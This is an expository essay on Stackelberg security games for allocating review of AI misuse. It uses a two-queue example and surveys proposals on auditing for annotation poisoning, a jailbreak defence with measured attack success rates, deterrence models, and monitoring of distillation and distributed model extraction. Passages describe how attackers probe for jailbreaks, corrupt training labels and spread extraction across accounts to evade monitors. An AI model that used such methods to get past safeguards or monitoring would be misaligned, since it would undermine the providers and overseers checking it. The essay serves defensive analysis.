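# How attacker assumptions can make security games misleading for AI deployment

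## How a security game works

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, inspectors or reviewers to protect every target at once, and an attacker, who chooses which target to attack. The defender first commits to a plan for dividing its protection among the targets, and the attacker studies the plan before responding. This order of moves comes from Stackelberg games, which economists first used to study competition between two firms. Police and other agencies have used security games to schedule patrols since 2007, when the ARMOR system went into service at Los Angeles International Airport. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using the same model to allocate limited effort for auditing and reviewing AI systems.

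Solving a security game gives the defender a schedule and an estimate of the loss to expect under it. Both depend on the defender's assumptions about the attacker.

### Why the attacker gets to choose

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear reactor give each possible failure a probability and weigh it by the damage it would do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to terrorism. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and the consequence of success.

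Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that probabilistic risk assessment breaks down when the hazard is a person who can observe the defences. Preparing for an earthquake doesn't change the chance that it happens, but an attacker can see the preparations and choose a weaker target. A defender who acts on an estimated attack probability may therefore change that probability. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely never happen.

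A defender's ranking of targets can still mislead if the attacker never sees it. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can strike one of two port cities, A or B. Both sides believe that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths in either to 200,000. An attack on B is more likely to succeed, so a defender who treats these probabilities as fixed would spend the whole budget on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. The attacker then strikes B if the attack would work, which has probability 0.6, and strikes A otherwise. Protecting only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000 (480,000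 in B and 96,000 in A).

The margin is modest, and Brown and Cox show that it reverses if the attacker's research can shift the odds only a little, in which case guarding B alone is correct. The choice between the two plans depends on how much the attacker will know when choosing, and none of the three factors in the formula accounts for that.

Ezell, whose work with colleagues had been criticized, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they assess probabilities, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative would scale to real analyses. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that analysts cannot account for things the attacker knows and they don't, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Both points seem right. The first applies to games as well as to the formula,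 because anyone who writes down an attacker's payoffs is also guessing what the attacker thinks. Brown and Cox recommend collecting all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than trusting a single model of the attacker, and choosing the plan with the best worst-case expected result across that collection.

### One reviewer and two queues

In a simple security game, an AI provider sorts suspicious requests into two queues, one for suspected hacking and one for suspected work on dangerous pathogens. It can review only one queue at a time. The players are the provider, who is the defender, and a person trying to misuse the model, who is the attacker. The two queues are the targets. A target's coverage is the probability that the defender is protecting or reviewing it when the attacker attacks it. If the hacking queue has coverage c, the pathogen queue has coverage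 1 − c.

A payoff is a number saying how good or bad an outcome is for a player. These are the payoffs, with the provider's written as losses:

| | Hacking request | Pathogen request |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's loss if nobody reviews it | 4 | 10 |
| Provider's loss if a reviewer sees it | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's gain if nobody reviews it | 6 | 2 |
| Attacker's gain if a reviewer sees it | 0 | 0 |

The provider fears pathogen requests most, but the attacker it has in mind mainly wants help with hacking, like a thief who wants to get into bank accounts and has little use for a pathogen. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, lists two features that this table shares with most such models. First, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender is covering it, so what happens at the other queue doesn't matter. Second,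 covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Suppose first that the provider ignores the attacker's choice and works from a forecast. Last year's logs show that 80 per cent of the misuse was hacking, and the provider treats that share as fixed. Its expected loss is

0.8 × 4(1 − c) + 0.2 × 10c = 3.2 − 1.2c,

which falls as c rises. The provider therefore reviews hacking all the time and expects to lose 2. An attacker who notices this gets nothing from hacking and 2 from pathogen work, sends a pathogen request, and costs the provider 10. Had the logs put hacking below 5/7, or about 71 per cent, the same arithmetic would have kept the reviewer on the pathogen queue permanently. The attacker would then have used the open hacking queue, for a loss of 4. Either way the forecast sends all of the protection to one place. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in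 *Nature plays with dice*, found the same contrast in a more general model where protection has a linear effect. Against chance, the best policy concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most impact, and against a strategic attacker it spreads them so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

### Commitment and best response

A defender can spread one reviewer over two queues by randomising. A mixed strategy sets the odds of each possible assignment, such as a three-in-four chance each day that the reviewer works on the hacking queue. Commitment means that the defender fixes those odds in advance and keeps to them. The attacker may learn the odds but not the draw for any particular day. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) gives the usual reason for assuming that attackers know the odds: real defences tend to stay the same after deployment,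 so a patient attacker can watch them and work them out.

A player can gain by committing to a strategy that the opponent can see. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, illustrate this with a game in which a leader picks one of two rows and a follower picks one of two columns. With the left column listed first, the leader's payoffs are 3 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. The follower's are 1 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. If both move at once, the leader plays the top row, which gives it 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is the left column, so the leader gets 3. If the leader can visibly commit to the bottom row, the follower prefers the right column, and the leader gets 4. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between the rows, the right column is still better for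 the follower, and the leader gets 4.5 on average. A defender setting a security schedule also steers the opponent's choice, by arranging coverage so that the attacker's most attractive target is one where the defender can bear the loss.

To steer an attacker, the defender must find the attacker's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against the defender's strategy. A hacking request gets through with probability 1 − c, so its expected payoff to the attacker is 6(1 − c). A pathogen request gets through with probability c, so its expected payoff is 2c. The table compares these payoffs as the provider shifts its reviewer towards hacking. The last column ignores the attacker's preferences and gives the larger of the provider's expected losses from the two queues.

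| Hacking coverage c | Worth of hacking to attacker | Worth of pathogen work to attacker | Attacker's choice | Provider's expected loss | Larger of the two possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | hacking | 4 | 4 |
| 0.29 (2/7) | 4.29 | 0.57 | hacking | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | hacking | 2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 | hacking | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie | 1 (if hacking) | 7.5 |
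| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | pathogen | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | pathogen | 10 | 10 |

The attacker's two options are equally good when 6(1 − c) = 2c, which gives c = 0.75. Up to that point the attacker chooses hacking and each extra hour on the hacking queue lowers the provider's expected loss, but beyond it the attacker switches and the loss jumps. At c = 0.75, the expected loss from an attack on the hacking queue is 4 × 0.25 = 1. This is the game's strong Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning the defender's best commitment when the attacker best-responds and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

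This result depends on the assumption about ties. At c = 0.75 the attacker has no reason to prefer either queue, and if it chose the other one, the provider would lose 7.5. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) calls it strong tie-breaking when the attacker is assumed to make the choice that favours the defender, and pessimistic tie-breaking when it is assumed to make the other. Most of the literature uses the strong convention, and *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons. A strong equilibrium always exists, while a pessimistic one may not, and the defender can often induce the favourable choice by moving slightly off the tie. With c = 0.74, for example, the attacker strictly prefers hacking, by 1.56 to 1.48, and the provider loses 1.04. The example also shows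 why a pessimistic equilibrium may not exist. The provider does better as c rises towards 0.75 but loses 7.5 at 0.75 itself, so no value of c is best. The strong convention is harmless mathematically, but in practice the provider has to know where the tie lies to move safely off it.

The same thing can happen with more than two targets. Sinha and colleagues work through a game with four targets and two guards in which the equilibrium coverage leaves the attacker indifferent, with an expected payoff of exactly zero at every target. The defender's payoff is −0.5 if the attacker picks the target that suits the defender best, but about −4.67 if the attacker picks the fourth target.

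### The general problem

With many targets the defender needs a list of coverages, x(1) to x(n), one for each target. Write Dcov(t) and Dunc(t) for the defender's payoffs from an attack on target t when t has cover and when it has none, and Acov(t) and Aunc(t) for the attacker's. The expected payoffs from an attack on t are

D(t, x) = x(t) · Dcov(t) + (1 − x(t)) · Dunc(t)

A(t, x) = x(t) · Acov(t) + (1 − x(t)) · Aunc(t).

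In words, the defender looks for the coverage that gives it the highest expected payoff, given that the attacker will strike whichever target is best for the attacker under that coverage. In symbols, with m guards and s for the target under attack:

maximise D(s, x) over s and x

subject to A(s, x) ≥ A(t, x) for every target t,

0 ≤ x(t) ≤ 1 for every target t, and x(1) + … + x(n) ≤ m.

The first constraint requires the attacker's target s to be a best response to the defender's strategy x. Maximising over s as well as x breaks ties between targets that are equally attractive to the attacker by choosing the one that is best for the defender.

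The problem looks hard to solve because the attacker's choice can change abruptly as the coverage changes. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The defender picks one target as the supposed victim, finds the best coverage that makes the attacker willing to strike it, repeats this for every other target, and keeps the best result. Each step is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The two queues require two steps. For the attacker to choose hacking, c can be at most 0.75, and the smallest loss is 1. For the attacker to choose the pathogen queue, c must be at least 0.75, and the smallest loss is 7.5, so the provider keeps the first solution.

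Working with coverages also keeps the problem small. Kiekintveld and colleagues count 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets. But the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is covered, so 100 coverage numbers are enough when any guard can go anywhere. Restrictions on who can guard what, such as the requirement that air marshals fly back to where they started, make the calculation harder.

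So far the defender has faced one kind of attacker. An attacker type is a kind of attacker, defined by its goals and abilities and represented by its own payoffs. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game the defender is unsure which type it faces and gives each type k a probability p(k). It still has to choose a single schedule, to which every type makes its own best response s(k), and it maximises the average

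p(1) · D₁(s(1), x) + p(2) · D₂(s(2), x) + …

where D₁ is the defender's payoff against type 1, and so on. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, give the example of an airport that puts a 20 per cent chance on a well-financed, hard-core adversary and an 80 per cent chance on an amateur. This brings fixed probabilities back into the model, but it attaches them to who the attacker is. Where the attack falls still depends on the schedule. In the two-queue example the thief is the only type and has a probability of 1.

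### Planning without a prediction

The provider could also refuse to guess what the attacker wants. The maximin strategy is the one whose worst possible result is the best available, whatever the attacker does. For the provider this means making the larger of its two possible losses, 4(1 − c) and 10c, as small as it can. The larger loss is smallest where the two are equal:

4(1 − c) = 10c, so c = 4/14 = 2/7.

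The reviewer now spends about 29 per cent of the time on hacking requests and 71 per cent on pathogen requests, and the expected loss is 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever queue the attacker picks. This guarantee applies only to the average over the reviewer's random schedule, so a single pathogen request that slips past still causes a loss of 10.

Against the thief, the maximin plan is worse than the equilibrium plan, with a loss of 2.86 compared with 1. The maximin plan's advantage is in the last column of the coverage table, where the equilibrium plan has a possible loss of 7.5.

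The two plans nearly reverse each other because the equilibrium equation, 6(1 − c) = 2c, contains only the attacker's gains, while the maximin equation contains only the provider's losses. If the provider's loss from a missed pathogen request were 1,000 instead of 10, the equilibrium would still leave the pathogen queue without review three-quarters of the time, and the predicted loss would still be 1.

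In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) study games in which any guard who can cover a group of targets may also cover just part of it. This is trivially true when each guard covers one target. They prove that in these games, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium strategy for the defender also minimizes the attacker's best attainable payoff, and that the defender can calculate this minimum from the attacker's payoffs alone. So in a large class of security games, coverage depends on the attacker's payoffs, the figures the defender is least able to check.

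The plans are the same in a zero-sum game, where one side gains whatever the other loses. If the attacker gained 4 from unreviewed hacking and 10 from unreviewed pathogen work, the equilibrium coverage would also be 2/7. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games in deployed systems are not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues give one reason, which is that an attacker caught by airport police may still benefit from the publicity. In the two-queue example, the whole gap between 1 and 2.86 comes from the provider's belief that the attacker wants something other than to hurt the provider as much as possible.

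### What the figure of 1 takes for granted

The provider can expect to lose only 1 if four things are true of the attacker, besides the favourable tie-breaking.

The provider has to know the ratio of the attacker's payoffs. Their absolute sizes don't affect the coverage here, since 0.75 is 6/(6 + 2). Korzhyk and colleagues describe the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs as "at best an approximation of the truth". They add that the defender is the one who needs this knowledge, because an attacker who can see the coverage does not need to know what the defender values.

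The attacker has to know that the odds of coverage are 75 to 25; a general impression that hacking requests get a lot of attention is not enough.

The attacker in the model also always chooses the better option, however small the difference. At a coverage of 0.74, hacking is better by only 0.08, on a scale where an unreviewed hacking request is worth 6, and the attacker still hacks every time.

Finally, the list of attacker types has to be correct. The provider's list includes only the thief, which amounts to giving a probability of zero to a group that would rather have the pathogen work.

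## Security games proposed for AI misuse and monitoring

AI companies face the two-queue problem on a large scale, because far more requests, training examples and accounts pass through their systems than their staff can check. Since 2025, researchers have proposed security games, or closely related Stackelberg games, for several parts of this work. Some proposals are outlines, and one is a working defence that its designers tested on four language models.

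### Where to send auditors and reviewers

Kim and colleagues outline games for three stages in a model's life cycle. During training, companies pay annotators to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give the kind they prefer. A dishonest annotator can deliberately mislabel some of the pairs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such data was enough to shift a model's answers. A company therefore can't ignore small amounts of bad data, but it doesn't have the resources to recheck everything. In the proposed game, the attacker chooses which data to corrupt, and the company commits to a policy for rechecking the data. The company moves first in the Stackelberg sense because it sets this policy before the attacker acts, even though the audit comes after the corruption.

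The audits have to be random, like airport patrols, because attackers can learn to get around a fixed pattern. Many current defences filter the data by fixed rules, such as a list of banned websites or a classifier that removes suspicious examples, and an attacker can learn to write examples that pass. Random checks that most often target the data with the most influence over the model would make passing the filter less useful to the attacker.

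Before release, an organisation has to test the model with a limited number of reviewers, who include human experts and weaker AI models. Kim and colleagues treat the fields where people will use the model, such as coding, medicine and law, as the targets. The model may make more errors in coding, but its errors in medicine can do more harm. The solution of the game determines how much reviewing each field gets, and the reviewers then look for failures using their normal methods. After release, a company that runs several models has to decide which model handles each task. Here the tasks are the targets, a more reliable model is the protection, and an "attack" is either a malicious prompt or an ordinary failure.

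In both the testing game and the deployment game, Kim and colleagues let the adversary stand for either a malicious person or chance, which call for different plans. The provider with two queues had to divide its reviewer's time differently for a fixed forecast, for a thief and for the worst case. A model that gives bad medical advice does not move its mistakes to fields without reviewers, so a company that treats ordinary errors as the work of an opponent will spread its reviewers too widely and miss errors it could have predicted.

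Kim and colleagues list other obstacles. To specify what an attacker gains by corrupting a label, the company would have to estimate how much that label changes the model's behaviour, while annotators may be colluding and the dataset keeps changing. The possible targets are harder to list than an airport's terminals, because people can ask a language model for almost anything and some failures appear only when several steps or several models combine. Attackers will see only part of the auditing policy. There are few records of real attacks from which a company might learn what attackers want. Human experts and weaker models used as reviewers overlook different things, and nobody has a good way to represent both as guards in one game.

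Kim and colleagues say it is conservative to assume that attackers see the policy, but they also ask what a defender could guarantee against a weaker opponent. They present this as a research agenda. They assign no payoffs and solve none of the games, so there is no result to test yet.

### A conversation as a game

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025, revised March 2026) built and ran a defence. Their game is a conversation between an attacker and a language model. The attacker wants a jailbreak, a reply that the model's safety training should have prevented. The defender can accept a prompt, refuse it, or redirect the conversation to something safer. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0.

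Han and Zhu's payoffs are zero-sum, so the defender, unlike the provider with two queues, doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. But a jailbreak that produces an insult counts the same as one that produces help with a pathogen. The payoffs also include no penalty for refusing, so a defender whose model refuses every request gets the best possible payoff.

In each round of the conversation, the defender replies and the attacker reads the reply before writing the next prompt. Han and Zhu therefore treat the defender as the leader in each round. They solve the game backwards from its end, so at every turn the defender picks the reply that leads to the best outcome, given the prompt the attacker would send next. Looking ahead matters most for redirection, which avoids harm immediately but may give the attacker something to build on two turns later. *MAGIC* (2026) reverses the order, with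 the attacker moving first by sending a prompt and the defender answering it. Both orders are accurate because prompts and replies alternate, and the choice of leader depends on where one starts counting. In both games the defender can block as many prompts as it likes, so neither has the scarcity that makes airport patrols hard to plan.

Nobody can write out every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu settle for a condition that applies only near the current one. Let v be 1 if the attacker's current prompt has produced a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't. Let v̄ be the average success of similar prompts that the attacker could have sent instead. The conversation is in a local ε-equilibrium if v = 0 and

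v̄ ≤ v + ε,

where ε is a tolerance. Since v is 0, this means that at most a fraction ε of the nearby prompts would work.

Han and Zhu distinguish three regimes. If v = 1, the defender has already failed. The definition has to exclude this case because the inequality still holds, since v̄ can't be more than 1. If v = 0 but many of the nearby prompts would work, they call the state fragile safety, because the defender stopped this prompt only by luck. If 60 of 100 variations succeed, for example, ε would have to be at least 0.6. If v = 0 and almost none of the nearby prompts would work, the conversation has reached the local equilibrium that the defence aims for. The definition doesn't specify how small ε has to be.

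It also averages over nearby prompts, whereas a best-responding attacker would look for the most successful one. If 2 in 100 nearby prompts work, v̄ is only 0.02 and the conversation looks stable, but an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

Han and Zhu call their defence the Purple Agent because it combines the work of a "red team" that attacks and a "blue team" that defends. It searches for prompts that would get past the model's safeguards and stores the ones that succeed, together with any real jailbreaks. When a new prompt is very close in meaning to a stored one, the Purple Agent blocks it before it reaches the model.

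To test the defence, Han and Zhu gave an automated attacker a fixed number of prompts and counted the jailbreaks. A basic version of the attacker explored without guidance, while a stronger version concentrated on whatever had worked best so far. These are the averages over five runs against the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Prompts allowed | Basic attacker, no defence | Basic attacker, with defence | Stronger attacker, no defence | Stronger attacker, with defence |
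|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The defence prevents about three-quarters of the basic attacker's jailbreaks at every prompt budget. Against the stronger attacker, which learns, it prevents 71 per cent at 50 prompts, 62 per cent at 100 and 50 per cent at 200. It was less effective on other models, where it cut the stronger attacker's successes at 100 prompts by 42 per cent on Qwen-Plus, 35 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B. The drop on Llama, from 33.8 successes to 27.2, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On all four models, the defence was less effective against the stronger attacker than against the basic one.

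Han and Zhu see signs of local equilibrium in these results. When they plotted the successful prompts by meaning, the prompts formed dense clusters without the defence and scattered points with it. But the stronger attacker still succeeded with about 39 of 200 prompts on DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who has no profitable moves left. Both attackers also search in the same general way as the Purple Agent's simulation, so the tests use the kind of attacker the defence's designers had in mind.

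It is unknown how often the Purple Agent would block harmless requests from ordinary users, such as chemistry students. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the defence is precise, but that number comes from sessions with an attacker, and they report no trial on harmless requests.

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025), a background chapter on the same subject, describes the assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs as "increasingly untenable in modern cyber contexts". The conversation game formally makes all three assumptions, but its working defence replaces the attacker's perfect best response with a limited search.

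### When an attack stops being worth the effort

A provider also has to decide how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do, and on repairing them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, begin with the optimistic case in which testing eventually finds everything. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing finds any given open attack with probability at least q, and repairs work and last. Then the chance that at least one attack is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − q)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and a q of 1 per cent, just under 1,000 rounds reduce that chance to at most 5 per cent.

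The guarantee weakens if longer conversations and new tools keep adding attacks. The testers still eventually reach every attack, but there may always be some they haven't reached yet, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan therefore ask how much protection would deter an attacker from looking for one.

In their game the defender commits to two rates. The discovery rate m measures how fast it finds and fixes weaknesses in advance, and the repair rate μ measures how fast it ends a break-in, so that a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an amount of effort, a. Each unit of effort costs the attacker c_A and adds r to the rate at which it finds a weakness. Both sides are racing to find the same weakness, and the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). It then earns v per unit of time until the repair. The attacker's expected payoff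 is

U(a) = (v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − c_A · a.

The attacker adds effort for as long as a little more of it earns more than it costs. The extra earnings per unit of effort are vrm / [μ(ra + m)²], which shrink as a grows. So if the very first bit of effort doesn't pay, no amount will. At a = 0 the extra earnings are vr/(mμ), and the attacker stays away if this is no more than c_A. Rearranged, the condition for deterrence is

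mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

In words, the discovery rate times the repair rate has to reach the attacker's value from success times its search productivity, divided by the cost of its effort. If the product falls short, the attacker searches up to the point where extra earnings equal extra cost, which is where ra + m = √(θm/μ). The defender wins the race with probability m/(ra + m), so the attacker's chance of success is

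p = 1 − √(mμ/θ).

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the formulas with v = 4 and r = c_A = 1, which makes θ = 4. The defender starts with m = μ = 1 and loses 8 for each unit of time that a break-in lasts. Raising m by one unit costs 1.5, and raising μ by one unit costs 2. The table compares three plans. The middle plan is the best by their calculation, and the last is the cheapest that satisfies the deterrence condition.

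| Plan | m | μ | Chance of a break-in | Spending | Expected loss from break-ins | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Best plan | 1.089 | 1.633 | 1/3 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2.309 | 1.732 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The defender does better by accepting a break-in one time in three than by deterring the attacker completely. With the other figures unchanged, complete deterrence is worthwhile only if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and don't claim to have fitted them to attack data. In their simulations, the attacker got in 49.8 per cent of the time when the defender spent nothing; the model predicted 50 per cent. The simulated attacker follows the model's equations, so the simulations are a check on the algebra and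 don't show how real attackers behave.

Better discovery can make an attacker try harder, because it has to search faster to win the race. With μ at 1 and θ at 4, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's best effort from 0.75 to 1 but lowers its chance of success from 75 per cent to 50. A provider that judged its defences by the number of attempts in its logs would conclude that they were getting worse.

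The attacker in this game knows both of the defender's rates, calculates its best effort exactly, and gains more the longer a weakness stays open. The last assumption fits a criminal who resells access to a hijacked account, but it fits poorly for someone who wants a single set of instructions and would keep them even if the weakness were repaired an hour later. If success were instead worth a lump sum V, the same derivation would give m ≥ Vr/c_A as the condition for deterrence, and faster repair would not deter anyone.

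An error in v, r or c_A changes θ, and therefore how much protection the defender needs. Attack cost is probably the easiest of the three to measure. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models by what it costs to find a jailbreak that works widely in a given field, and reports large differences between companies and fields. It also raises the possibility that people stopped by one model's safeguards will look for another model. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, an attacker who gives up gets 0 and does no further harm. If a competitor's model had weaker safeguards, the attacker would be easier to drive away, but the harm might still happen.

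### Watching accounts

Providers also watch how accounts behave over time. Among the 2026 models of this work, one of the most fully developed concerns distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, imagine a competitor that buys n tokens, or small pieces of text, from a leading company's model, trains its own model on them and sells access to it. The leading company detects this with a probability d(n) that rises with n. If it does, the competitor pays a penalty S and has to leave the market. Writing R for the competitor's revenue and p₁ for the price of a token, its expected profit is

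R · (1 − d(n)) − S · d(n) − n · p₁.

Sen and colleagues prove that for any price there is a finite penalty large enough to make buying nothing the competitor's best choice, but that penalty can be enormous. In the special case where they calculate its size, it has to be at least M · p₁/d(1), where M is the size of the market and d(1) is the chance of catching a competitor that has bought a single token. If that chance is one in a million, the penalty has to be at least a million times M · p₁. They also warn that full deterrence would protect the leading company from competition and let it keep its prices high.

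In the two-queue example, a penalty can deter the attacker without the provider hiring more reviewers. An attacker whom the reviewer catches there gets 0, so at least one queue is always worth trying. Suppose instead that a caught attacker loses 4. If c is the coverage of the hacking queue and 1 − c that of the pathogen queue, a hacking request is worth 6(1 − c) − 4c and a pathogen request 2c − 4(1 − c). At c = 0.65, these values are −0.5 and −0.1, so the attacker does better by staying away. But the provider has to be able to impose the penalty, and a person who signs up under a false name may lose only the account.

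False accounts also weaken detection. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, finds that when requests are the only evidence, a monitor can detect a campaign spread over many accounts only if the campaign stands out more than every group of ordinary users who behave alike in the same week. Sen and colleagues allow for failed detection and suggest that the leading company could instead undercut the competitor by releasing a cheaper model of its own, which requires no monitoring. This might work against a business, but it would not stop a person who wants help with a pathogen.

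In the two-queue game, the provider knows its coverage because it sets the reviewer's schedule, and a reviewer who sees a bad request always stops it. Real monitoring depends on detectors whose accuracy the provider has to estimate. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no public dataset of labelled misuse for estimating it, so Lee simulated one for an imaginary AI company, including the late and mistaken labels that a real moderation team would have. Lee then trained a detector and scored it on a measure that reflects both how many attacks it catches and how many of its alarms are correct, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the simulated moderation labels.

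The size of that gap depends on the errors Lee built into the simulation. Still, a real company has only its own team's labels, so it could badly misjudge how well its monitoring works. Lee places Stackelberg solvers near the top of a ladder of methods, each of which needs reliable estimates from the one below. Lee warns that decisions based on poor estimates are "confidently wrong".

Most of the people a provider monitors are innocent. The basic security game leaves them out, but research on benefit fraud includes them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that pays applicants according to what they report about themselves. The agency knows how common each kind of applicant is, but not which kind any given person is. It commits to an audit probability for each possible report and fines anyone it catches lying. In one of their examples, a low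 claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the fine for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, a person who qualifies only for the low payment expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so honesty is the better choice when p is above 1/4.

At exactly 1/4 the applicant is indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that the applicant lies. This pessimistic tie-breaking can leave the defender without an exact optimum, as in the two-queue game. An AI provider could use similar arithmetic to screen accounts, for instance when giving verified biologists access to capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. It would need to know what the access was worth to an impostor and what penalty it could impose.

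Some audits involve no visible commitment. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies inspections of whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models as the law requires. Such audits usually come without warning, so neither the auditor nor the company sees the other's choice, and the paper models them as moving simultaneously. A provider that can keep its monitoring secret may be in a similar position, whereas one whose users can probe the system every day is closer to the Stackelberg case.

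*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), which deals with monitoring inside organisations, describes the people being monitored in the most detail. Users may be loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious, and they can change type over time. The monitors assign probabilities to each user's type. The games of Kim and colleagues, Han and Zhu, and Majumdar and Chavan include no such probabilities, so they can't represent a defender's uncertainty about whether it faces a thief or a group that wants the pathogen work.

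## Errors in what the attacker is assumed to want

The provider with two queues reviews hacking requests 75 per cent of the time because it believes that an unreviewed hacking request is worth 6 to the attacker and an unreviewed pathogen request is worth 2. Suppose the unreviewed pathogen request is actually worth 2.1. The attacker then expects 0.75 × 2.1 = 1.575 from a pathogen request and 1.5 from a hacking request, so it sends the pathogen request. The provider's expected loss is 7.5 instead of 1.

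An error in the other direction does much less harm. If the pathogen request is worth only 1, the attacker still chooses hacking and the provider still loses 1, though it could have cut that loss to 0.57 by shifting more review to the hacking queue. This asymmetry makes a best guess a bad number to plan with. If the true value is as likely to be above 2 as below it, the provider at 75 per cent coverage expects to lose (1 + 7.5)/2 = 4.25, which is more than the 2.86 it could lose at most under the maximin plan.

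The provider can protect itself by reviewing hacking requests a little less often than the equilibrium recommends. An attacker who values a pathogen request at w prefers hacking as long as w is below 6(1 − c)/c. The table shows how large w can be before the attacker switches to pathogen requests.

| Hacking coverage c | Pathogen value at which the attacker switches | Loss below that value | Loss above it |
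|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 0.74 | 2.11 | 1.04 | 7.4 |
| 0.70 | 2.57 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.29 (2/7) | 15 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Backing off to 0.70 reduces the provider's payoff by 0.2 and tolerates a value up to about 2.57. This is worthwhile if the provider sees more than about a 3 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 2.57, since 0.2 is about 3 per cent of the 6.5 at stake. If a missed pathogen request meant a loss of 1,000 for the provider instead of 10, a chance of 0.03 per cent would be enough.

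### Why the best plan sits on a tie

As long as the attacker keeps choosing the same target, the defender's expected loss changes linearly with coverage, so it is lowest at one end of the range where this holds. At each end, either the schedule has no randomness, such as reviewing hacking all the time, or the attacker is about to switch targets. An optimal schedule that needs randomness therefore tends to leave the attacker indifferent between two targets, and the defender is usually much better off if the attacker chooses one rather than the other.

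Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove a general version of this in *Pure or Unstable*. They call a commitment unstable if the attacker has another best response that leaves the defender worse off. If the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the defender has a single optimal commitment, which either involves no randomisation or is unstable. The harm is seldom negligible. When the defender's payoffs are drawn from between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is randomised and has a gap of at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W for large W. In the two-queue game the gap is 6.5.

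Their theorem concerns games in which every combination of moves has its own payoff. Payoffs in a security game follow a stricter pattern, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover games with many targets. But Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) reach the same view of security games in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* by looking at how the algorithms work. An algorithm that wastes no coverage moves it from targets the attacker finds unattractive to tempting ones, until several are equally tempting. They write that such ties are "not rare corner cases".

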